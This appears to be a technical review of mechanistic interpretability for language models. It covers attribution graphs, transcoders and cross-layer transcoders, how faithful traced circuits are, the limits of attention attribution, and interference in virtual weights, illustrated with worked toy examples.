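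In the multiple-choice question, heads attended to option B because of a "correct answer" feature there. Suppressing that feature on B and adding it to another option changed the model's answer. But the team couldn't find out how the model determined which answer was correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

A graph can mislead if it leaves out which attention heads carry each edge. For example, Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set does so when they clash. They had expected Claude to recall the right colour and compare it with the one in the question. In both cases the edges come from fairly generic features on "banana", which don't clearly explain the different answers.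 The answers differ mainly because different heads carry the information. When the team replaced "yellow" with "red" in the query input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

### Limits of the attention methods

The attention weight at one position also depends on the scores at other positions. If "Sally" scores 4 and the only other position scores 0, "Sally" gets 98% of the attention. If the other position also scores 4, "Sally" gets 50%, although none of its feature pairs have changed. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes the same point about scores calculated from SAE features, so it also measures features after the scores have become weights. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs at every position, including those that reduce attention, but someone has to look through the list to find the pairs that mattered.

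Using SAEs also makes edges through an MLP layer depend on which neurons are active for that prompt, a problem that transcoders had solved. The team had tried two alternatives that would have avoided this, but they left larger errors and produced graphs dominated by error nodes. One was the multitoken transcoder, described in an earlier update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Each of its features has its own mix of the original heads' attention patterns, which determines how the feature moves between positions.

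Other groups have trained dictionaries specifically for attention. The LessWrong post *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* describes a pair of transcoders, one for queries and one for keys. Much of the variation in attention scores is among scores so low that their weights are practically zero. An ordinary SAE would use features to represent that variation, so the pair is trained to reproduce the attention pattern instead. In the OpenMOSS graphs for Qwen3 on Neuronpedia, sparse units replace the attention layers, and each unit moves information along a single direction. But this adds a second learned approximation, which can differ from the original model.

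Some methods from 2026 don't use a replacement model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, and attributes high scores to queries and keys that align in one of them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, which uses a single run of the original model to find the signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. These methods avoid transcoder errors, but they explain only where heads attend, not what the MLPs compute.

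A more drastic option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that its heads attend to few positions. The sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. The resulting circuits belong to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

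Labels for heads have the same weakness as labels for features. Kamath and colleagues name a head after what it does on the prompt they are studying, and don't expect that to be its only role. Anthropic has since released HeadVis, a tool for looking at heads across many texts. One reason for building it, according to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, is that heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on a narrow dataset.

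### Features that are off

Attribution graphs contain only active features, but sometimes a model gives an answer because a feature stayed off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1, and receives 3 from the wording of a question and −2.5 from the name "Michael Jordan". The total is 0.5, so the feature is off and doesn't appear in the graph. Without the name, the total would have been 3, and Claude might have declined to answer. The graph shows how the answer "basketball" was promoted but not what prevented a refusal.

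Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters, but choosing one from tens of millions is harder. Ameisen and colleagues compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about "Michael Batkin", a name the model doesn't know, and looked at features active for at least one of the two. This works when someone can think of the right comparison, but that requires a hypothesis, and some of the method's appeal is that researchers can explore a graph without one. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that would switch on if a single other feature were removed. Lindsey and colleagues still list among their open questions the general problem of finding the suppression that kept a model from behaving differently.

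### What the analyst adds

Researchers have to group features to make a readable diagram. No single feature was active on all twelve "during" prompts, so a box labelled "say 'during'" has to contain several narrower features, which differ from prompt to prompt. Two diagrams can therefore have boxes with the same label that share no features. This makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on another.

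The grouping also affects the arrows. Ameisen and colleagues compute the strength of an arrow between two groups as an average over the features in the receiving group, giving less weight to features that get most of their input from within the group. Moving one feature to a different group can change several arrows even though the underlying graph stays the same. Group size matters for experiments too. In the acronym example, the group for "say a word starting with D" has six features, while the one for a second letter A has only one. Reversing that single feature's activation had little effect on the answer, and the team had to push it five times as far to see a clear effect. Someone who tried only the weaker intervention might have concluded that the feature was unimportant.

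To reduce the manual work, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) measures how each feature responds to prompts that vary one concept at a time, then groups features that respond in similar ways. The accompanying LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports that the selected features averaged 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on two graphs about capital cities, from a CLT for Gemma-2-2B. The post expresses low confidence that the method would work on long chains of reasoning or adversarial prompts. Both scores depend on which features stay in the graph, so they would be the same even if every group had the wrong label.

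## Does a traced path match the mechanism the original model uses?

A graph could have no error nodes and accurate labels and still describe the wrong mechanism. Training rewards a transcoder for producing the same outputs as an MLP layer, however it computes them. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by very different steps. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement model's internal steps match the original model's.

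A traced path may not match the original model's mechanism even when reconstruction is perfect. Suppose an MLP layer computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal throughout the training data. A transcoder that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ has no reconstruction error on that data, but a graph built from it traces the output to $x_2$ instead of $x_1$. The mistake shows up only on an input where the two values differ, or when a researcher changes one and not the other.

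SAEs are less exposed to this problem than transcoders. A transcoder is a proposed account of how a layer works, and that account can be false. Olah argues that SAE features only have to describe what the activations contain, so a poor choice of features makes the computation harder to follow but doesn't misdescribe it.

Anthropic's training method limits how far a traced path can diverge from the original model's mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues train the CLT on a broad range of text and require it to match the output of every MLP layer, not just the model's final answer. Olah notes that if two sorting algorithms had to have the same memory contents after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. But in two small examples where researchers know the original mechanism exactly, this constraint was not enough to make the traced path match it.

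### A feature for one memorised example

The original "model" in Olah's example is a single layer that computes the absolute value of each entry of its input:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The right-hand side is the true mechanism, which has two features for each entry. In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the true features almost exactly.

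Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, recur in the data. When it made up 5% of the examples, the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

$$p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

This feature fires on $p$ and writes $p$. Nothing in the original layer treats $p$ as special.

A numerical example shows why training favours it. Let $\lambda = 2$ and $b = 5$. On the repeated input, $p \cdot x = 3$, so the activation is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1 and the output is exactly right. One feature replaces three, which cuts the sparsity penalty on this input to about a third.

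To get this saving, the three ordinary features have to stay off when $p$ appears, and Olah found that they had rotated to do so. The feature for the first entry might become $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5x_2 - 0.5x_3)$, which is 1 on (1, 0, 0) and 0 on $p$. On (1, 1, 0) it gives 0.5 when the right answer is 1. If entries are rarely active together, this error adds little to the training loss.

The memorised feature needs both a repeated example and a sparsity penalty. Olah varied the two and found that their product determined how much memorisation occurred. To measure memorisation, Olah took each feature's output on $p$, computed its length along the direction of $p$, and subtracted the feature's largest contribution to any one of the three entries, counting negative results as zero. The memorised feature outputs (1, 1, 1), which scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. An ordinary feature that outputs (1, 0, 0)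 scores zero, because 0.58 − 1 is negative. Olah calls this measure crude, and it only works if someone already knows which example to look for.

The remedy that Olah tested compares slopes as well as outputs. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the three entries that matter here, the Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{MLP} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{TC} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

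In the original, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, all three outputs depend on all three inputs. The reconstruction error at $p$ is zero, but the squared difference between the two tables is 27. Jacobian matching adds this difference to the training loss. Computing the full tables would be very expensive for a real model, so Olah instead compares how the two layers respond to a small change in a random direction $v$:

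$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{MLP}\,v - J_{TC}\,v\|^2$$

Averaged over many directions, this equals the full difference up to a constant factor, and it takes little compute. In the toy model, the new penalty removed the memorised feature, but the three ordinary features remained slightly rotated.

Olah points out limits to this remedy. A transcoder could match the slopes using features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but still very steep. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian will contain one large component for that concept and nine small ones left over from the others, and a good account of the mechanism should ignore those nine. Real models also memorise some of their training text, so a feature for one repeated passage could be accurate. Olah could tell whether such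 a feature was accurate only because the original function was known.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured the same kind of mismatch in a real model, Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same pattern of slopes. Nearly all of the agreement came from features that each closely match a single neuron. The remaining features reached about 0.05 on their own. The 0.3 is hard to interpret because superposition should keep even a good transcoder below 1, and nobody knows how far below. The 0.05 is more worrying because it suggests that the remaining features contribute to reconstruction without tracking how the layer responds to small changes.

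Transcoders still seem to come closer to the true computation than SAEs do. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model designed so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. On average, the closest transcoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true one, compared with 0.465 for an SAE trained on the layer's outputs.

### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

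A CLT can also go wrong because its features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, demonstrates this with a tiny network with hand-set weights. The network has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each +1 or −1, and computes whether both $a \neq b$ and $c \neq d$.

The first layer has four neurons, which check for the two differences:

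$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, then $e$ and $g$ are both 1, so $i = 1$. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and $i = 0$.

The team trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. The per-layer transcoders recovered the two steps, with second-layer features that read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. With enough pressure for sparsity, the CLT had no active features in its second layer and used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of these each activate on one of the four combinations for which the answer is yes, and write both the intermediate results and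 the final answer. The other four activate when the two values in a pair are equal, and cancel the unwanted intermediate results.

This shortcut is possible because the final answer is also a sum of four one-step features. One of them is

$$\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

which is 1 on the combination above and 0 on the other 15. The other three have the same form with different signs. A graph based on these features shows the inputs leading straight to the answer, although in the original the answer depends on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

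Sparsity penalties encourage the shortcut because a feature that is already active can write to more layers with little added penalty. A Top-k rule counts only active features, so the extra writing does not count toward its limit. Anthropic's penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{9} = 3$, whereas nine separate features would have a total length of 9. The tanh in the penalty further lowers the single feature's penalty relative to that of the nine features, because it levels off as the length grows.

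The same property lets CLTs shorten paths by merging chains of features that repeat the same concept. But in Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer graph, the Copenhagen chain includes more than repetition: the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through later layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful if the original model also works this way.

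In principle, blocking what an earlier layer passes to a later one can distinguish harmless merging from a skipped step. The behaviour should stay mostly intact if several layers only strengthen the same signal, but it should break, as it does in the toy network, if the later layer needs the earlier result to compute something new.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

The toy-network researchers looked for the same pattern in GPT-2-small. They trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders in matched ways, with about 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The researchers also compared graphs from existing transcoders for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts. Features in the first two layers made nearly all of the contribution to the top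 prediction with the CLT, whereas the contribution was spread fairly evenly across layers with per-layer transcoders.

These results fit the theory, but they would also occur if CLTs worked as intended. A feature that replaces a chain of repeated features has to be at the start of the chain, so successful merging also moves activity into early layers.

A case study of the MIT licence, a standard text that accompanies much free software, is more informative. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the licence's passage "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features together produce "sell". One promotes forms of that word, and the other fires in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. This suggests that the model combines ordinary grammar with memory of the licence. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the present-tense features. Its "sell"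 features connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model simply looks up the memorised text.

To check whether the present-tense features were specific to the licence, the team wrote 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features fired in the right places on 11 of the verb-list prompts and on none of the controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is fairly good evidence that the CLT missed something that affects Gemma's output. It doesn't prove that the per-layer graph is right, and the team accepts that the intermediate structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

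*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports preliminary evidence from two open CLTs that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. If resemblance to a neuron is a sign of faithfulness, as the Jacobian results suggest, the cross-layer connections are the least trustworthy part of a CLT. But a concept that several layers build together wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

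### Is faithfulness more than behaving alike on new inputs?

In an online discussion of the toy network, one commenter asked the team to find inputs on which the CLT gives a different answer from the original. The commenter thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The team replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two models could give the same answer to every multiplication problem, one using repeated addition and the other the method taught in school, and a description of how the first multiplies would still be wrong for the second.

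The Boolean example can show both sides of this disagreement. Consider the simplified one-step version, which is just the sum of the four features. It agrees with the original on the 16 training inputs and also, as it happens, whenever all four inputs lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Here are four cases:

| Case | Original $i$ | One-step $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ b=-1,\ c=1,\ d=-1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $a=1,\ b=-1,\ c=1,\ d=1$ | 0 | 0 |
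| $a=2,\ b=-1,\ c=1,\ d=1$ | 1 | 0 |
| First case, with $e$ set to zero after the first layer | 0 | 1 |

The third case is the kind of failure the commenter wanted to see, but someone who tested only values between −1 and 1 would never find it. The fourth case reveals the difference without unusual input, because it changes an intermediate result that the original uses and the one-step version doesn't.

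The shortcut may do no harm if someone only wants to predict answers to ordinary questions. It matters when they want to know which steps the original model takes, such as whether it works out an intermediate result or recalls the answer from memory. It also matters when they plan to edit a step, since the edit will have the wrong effect if the original model doesn't use that step.

Other commenters objected that a CLT with a single layer of features could represent this function, and that the licence example might just be one CLT missing one feature. The team agreed with much of this. They claim that the training loss makes such omissions likely and that perfect reconstruction doesn't rule them out.

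### Comparing predicted and actual effects

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the original model. This is awkward with a CLT because each feature writes to many layers. If the change at layer 3 is partly caused by the change at layer 2, adding both while the model runs would count that effect twice.

Constrained patching calculates what each MLP output in a chosen range of layers should be after a feature is changed, then holds the outputs at those values. The MLP layers after that range run normally, while attention patterns stay frozen throughout. Since this nearly guarantees the direct effects, the informative test is whether changing feature A also affects a later feature C that A reaches only through feature B.

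In one test, the researchers switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much each later feature changed. The Spearman correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and its actual effect was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which effects will be large. But the correlation doesn't reflect whether an effect is positive or negative, and it would be the same if every predicted effect were ten times too large. Direct connections probably also make some of the agreement automatic.

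Of three measures, a feature's total influence through all paths best predicted how much removing the feature would change the output, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. The intermediate steps in the graph therefore carry information about what happens in the model.

The researchers also compared the whole local replacement model with the original. They made the same change to the residual stream at one token position in both models and measured how similar the effects were in later layers. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4.

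For example, suppose the change moves the original model's activations by (1, 0). A replacement model whose activations move by (0.8, 0.6) would have exactly these scores. It reproduces 80% of the real movement, but adds a movement of 0.6 in a direction in which the original's activations don't move.

The discrepancies compound over later layers. The predicted direction becomes less accurate gradually, but the predicted size can be far off. For example, if the true change were (1, 0), a prediction of (1.6, 1.2) would have a cosine similarity of 0.8 but a squared error of 1.8, while predicting no change would give an error of 1. Ameisen and colleagues suspect frozen normalisation is the cause, because normalisation in the original model can shrink a change that makes the residual stream larger.

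Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they predicted direction slightly worse and size clearly worse, so better reconstruction did not bring better faithfulness here. Per-layer transcoders and CLTs had similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders' errors were smaller one layer after the change but, for the largest dictionary, grew slightly faster over several layers. By this measure, CLTs are not obviously less faithful overall, although an average over many changes could easily miss a particular skipped step.

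A graph can thus be reliable for small changes and nearby layers but not for large changes and distant ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this explicit by defining an attribution as faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, whose effects it must predict to within a stated margin of error.

### What the choice of layers and groups does to a test

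The experiments on individual prompts, such as the acronym and the addition problem, are less demanding tests than the comparisons above. For each group of features, Ameisen and colleagues tried different end points for the range of layers and reported the one that suppressed the model's answer most.

They had a reason to try several ranges, since one that is too long covers the later features that should respond and prevents them from responding. But reporting the best of many attempts makes an accidental success more likely. Suppose there are 17 possible end points, and each has a 5% chance of producing a convincing effect by accident. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one such effect would be $1 - 0.95^{17}$, or 58%. The real figure is presumably lower, because neighbouring ranges give similar results, but it is still higher than 5%.

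A stricter test would use the results for all the end points. In the graph for "DAG", the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. If the graph is right, suppressing them should have a steady effect for ranges that end before layer 13, and an effect that shrinks as the range extends further. This prediction is much more specific than predicting only that the answer will become less likely.

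Changing whole groups of features also weakens a test. If only one of six features in a group has an effect, suppressing all six will still confirm the arrow from that group, even though the edges from the other five are wrong. Researchers also often push features to the negative of their normal activation or further, because setting them to zero changes too little. Ameisen and colleagues think their features capture only part of each mechanism, so a stronger push is needed to make up for the rest. They describe their validation as very coarse and say that, ideally, a graph would predict the effect of any single feature on any other at every layer.

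The results are most convincing when the graph predicts a particular wrong answer. It correctly predicted 98 for 36 + 59, although the matching prediction of 92 failed. The researchers had chosen the layers that weakened the right answer most, but that choice doesn't explain why the wrong answer that replaced it had the predicted size and last digit.

Some later work uses stricter controls. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied circuit tracing to FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. They scaled features up or down and let the rest of the model run, including attention and the 38 final blocks that their graphs don't cover. For ten experiments, annotators compared the images without knowing which came from the altered model.

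One experiment tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. With the same number of features changed, those chosen from the graph fixed the colour more often than the target feature alone. They also destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they tend to be active together with the target. This second comparison tests whether the graph is more useful than a list of related features. The team built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention succeeded. Each graph explains a single feature at one step of image generation, so the results support parts of a mechanism but not a full account of how the model generates the image.

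### Comparison with mechanisms already known

In the greater-than task, GPT-2-small usually continues a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this to particular MLP neurons, which suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. The neurons' effects shift with the starting year.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2-small and built a graph for this prompt. It selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs, then ran the prompt with every possible starting year to see which years each feature promoted.

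Many of the features are relevant, but few behave like the known neurons. The top feature for the answer "18" mainly promotes years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another contributes only when the starting year is between 1706 and 1714, and a third only when it is 1711. One fairly influential feature promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

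The CLT also had features with no clear counterpart among the neurons. One of them promotes even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it fires just before the second half of a contrast, for example on "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, but the evidence is limited to this one feature's activating texts and output effects.

The narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than like a general comparison. They resemble the memorised feature in Olah's example, but the evidence doesn't show that they have the same cause. The team chose all of the features from a single prompt about 1711, so we would expect some to respond only to years around 11. Many narrow features could also add up to the same comparison that the neurons make. The analysis measured each feature's direct effect on the output in isolation, which leaves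 out its effects through other features. The team suggests that selecting features over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

So the CLT found features related to the task without the original study's laborious experiments, but the test did not show that it had recovered the same mechanism. Other groups have rebuilt Anthropic's tracing method and, according to Lindsey and colleagues, reproduced many of its original findings. This is evidence that the findings don't depend on one team's code, but weaker evidence that they are faithful to the original model, since transcoders trained on similar losses may learn the same shortcuts.

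Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) later found features matching these neurons in three open transcoders. Removing those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other transcoder features for the same task matched the neurons less closely and had no strong causal effect. This suggests that a transcoder can contain the real mechanism along with extra features added by training, and that an intervention can help tell them apart.

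### Training for faithfulness

These failures have led researchers to look for training methods that reward the right steps as well as the right outputs. For CLTs, *Unfaithful Circuits* favours penalising a feature's decoder vectors separately for each layer. One feature writing to nine layers would then incur about the same penalty as nine features, so training would no longer favour the single feature. The team had not tried this, but a commenter who had experimented a little with it on Qwen3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers, and found the penalty harder to tune. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, for example five. This would prevent long shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip steps within its range.

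A more radical option is to train the language model itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires that the interventions used to define an attribution produce states that occurred during the model's training, whereas steering often pushes a model into unfamiliar states. This approach can help with an existing model only if it is trained further.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains transcoders to preserve the model's final output probabilities while replacing all MLP layers together. This could encourage later features to correct the errors of earlier ones, which would improve the output but not match what the original layers do. The paper therefore tests each set of transcoders in three ways. In the first, every layer receives the original model's activations. In the second, each layer receives what the earlier replacements produced, including their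 errors. In the third, only one layer is replaced at a time. If each transcoder did exactly what its layer does, the three scores would be similar, so a large gap suggests that some transcoders do not match their layers.

Similar scores do not prove faithfulness, however. The CLT in the Boolean example reconstructs both layers perfectly, so it would pass all three tests on its training inputs while skipping a step. Detecting the skipped step requires changing the intermediate result, as when $e$ is set to zero, and checking whether the answer changes too.

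## Are the connections between features fixed, or do they change with the prompt?

Even a graph that passes tests like these describes only one prompt. It can show that the "6 + 9" feature helped Claude add 36 and 59, but not what else that feature connects to. Transcoders can help us find out, because part of every connection between features depends only on trained weights.

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path from a source feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ in a CLT. The source's output can stay in the residual stream at the same token until the target reads it. Attention heads can carry the output to a target on a later token. The source can also change other features, which then affect the target.

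The direct path contributes $a_i V_{ij}$ to the target's input, where $a_i$ is the source's activation and $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight:

$$V_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_i \le \ell < \ell_j} d_i^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot e_j$$

As in the formula for a graph edge, $d_i^{\,\ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$ and $e_j$ is the target's encoder row. If we ignore normalisation, no term in the virtual weight depends on the prompt, so the weight is the same for every text.

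In the earlier example of how edges are computed, source 1 wrote (1, 0.5) and the target's encoder was (0.4, 1), which gives a virtual weight of 0.9. With an activation of 3 on the target's own token, the source would contribute 2.7. But it was on an earlier token and reached the target through a head with an attention weight of 0.8, so it contributed 2.16. If the head's attention weight on that token were 0.1 on another prompt, the contribution would be 0.27.

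| Path | Same on every prompt | Changes with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The virtual weight | The source's activation |
| Through attention | The decoders, the heads' matrices and the target's encoder | The source's activation and the attention weights |
| Through other features | The weights along the way | Which features in between are active, and how strongly |

*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) makes a similar distinction for features that respond to a biology textbook. Its static graph contains possible pathways, and a dynamic graph shows which are active in a chosen passage.

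In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give some evidence on how much graphs vary between prompts. Their graphs explain the score of a linear probe, such as one for toxicity, rather than the model's next word. Across 100 prompts for each of four concepts, the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in the graphs 6–21 times as often as a random feature. They interpret this as a shared core surrounded by features that differ from prompt to prompt. Some of the difference follows from how the features were selected, since a feature that is rarely present could hardly be a good predictor. Even the most important toxicity feature, which fires on insults about people's intelligence or sanity, was present on only about half of the prompts.

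### Large weights that do nothing

Although virtual weights are fixed, it can be hard to read the model's general algorithms directly from them. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model. Some of its largest virtual weights connected it to related features, such as one for the sport ultimate frisbee, but many connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

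The likely cause is superposition. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that when a space holds more features than it has dimensions, the connections between those features have to share the space too. In the example of three arrows in a plane, suppose a model should copy each feature only to its own output. The ideal weights are 1 from each feature to its own output and 0 to the other two. But if the features have to pass through the plane, the actual weights are the dot products of the arrows, which are 1 for a feature's own output and −0.5 for each of the other two.

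The six weights of −0.5 are interference weights, which exist only because the space is crowded and don't help the model's behaviour. They do no harm when only one feature is active, but when the three features have strengths of 2, 1 and 0, they erase the second feature, as happened with the simple SAE encoder.

We know the ideal weights in this example, but nobody knows them for a language model. Olah and colleagues therefore also consider a definition based on the training loss, under which a weight is interference if removing it would lower the loss or leave it unchanged. Testing every weight this way is impractical for a large model, since a CLT with 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of pairs of features.

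Checking whether two features are ever active together takes less compute. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features that appear in their addition graphs and examined all their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest 0.0001% of positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in this text. They treat this as suggestive of interference rather than proof, because some of these connections might matter on rarer text.

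### Weighting connections by use

One way to filter out interference is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how the two features are used. Ameisen and colleagues call their version target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$\text{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

The averages are over a large sample of text. The ratio is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is more active. Ameisen and colleagues first used a version that counted every token on which the target was active, however weakly, but changed it because weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning.

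Three invented cases show what the formula does:

| Case | Virtual weight | Ratio | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two features are never active together | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The source is very active whenever the target is on | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |
| The source always switches the target off | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The correction is meant for the first case. When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many unrelated features disappeared from the top of the list, while the related ones stayed.

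In the second case, a weight fifty times smaller gets the higher score. The arithmetic is right, since a source with activation 20 does add 2 to the target's input. But a feature that is strongly active throughout computer code, for example, may add a similar amount to many targets, which does little to explain why this particular target fires. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA scores. They conclude that TWERA relies heavily on usage statistics and does more than remove large interference weights.

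In the third case, TWERA misses a real connection. It becomes less likely to detect that one feature suppresses another as the suppression becomes more reliable. For example, features for familiar names keep Claude's "can't answer" features off. If a name feature does this every time, the two are never active together, so the connection scores zero, just as interference would.

The scores also depend on which texts researchers use. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Circuit Insights* and propose WeightLens, which needs no dataset. For each feature, WeightLens looks for tokens and earlier features whose direct connections to it are much stronger than the rest. It adds the tokens from those earlier features' descriptions, runs all the candidate tokens through the model, and keeps only those that activate the feature.

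This produced a description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These descriptions were at least as clear as ones based on activating texts, but the features more often fired on text that didn't match their descriptions. Many of the remaining features depend on context, so no single token reliably activates them. Fixed weights therefore seem to explain features that respond to particular words much better than features that respond to what a passage is about.

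### Addition on 10,000 problems

Another way to avoid interference is to study only features active on one narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran all 10,000 problems, kept the features active on at least ten of them, and examined the virtual weights between these features. For the smaller 18-layer model, they published a map of the connections among 2,931 features.

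Most of these connections made sense given the problems on which each feature fires. Features for sums ending in 5 receive input from features for "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and other pairs with such sums. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. These connections generalize the circuit for 36 + 59 to problems for which nobody drew a graph.

Addition is an unusually favourable case for studying connections, as it was for checking labels. Yet even for addition, virtual weights don't capture how attention brings the two numbers to the equals sign, where most of the addition features are active. Outside addition, Ameisen and colleagues found global connections mostly hard to understand. One exception was Claude's general "harmful requests" features, which receive input from features for specific kinds of harm.

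### Testing the weights of a tiny model

The evidence for interference in language models was indirect until August 2026, when Turner, Wu and Batson measured it in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They replaced the model's MLP with a transcoder and multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. Together with the transcoder's error, these weights reproduce the original model exactly.

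They scored these weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight $V$ that leads directly to an output token, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,V^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[a^2\,p\,(1-p)\big]$$

where $a$ is the source's activation and $p$ is the probability that the model gives the token. Suppose the source has activation 1. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0008, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.125. The larger weight has less effect because other paths have already made its token very unlikely.

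Helpfulness is the average rise in the training loss when researchers remove the weight. A negative value means the model predicts better without the weight. Helpfulness is closer to what we want to know, but calculating it for many weights takes a lot of computation even in such a small model.

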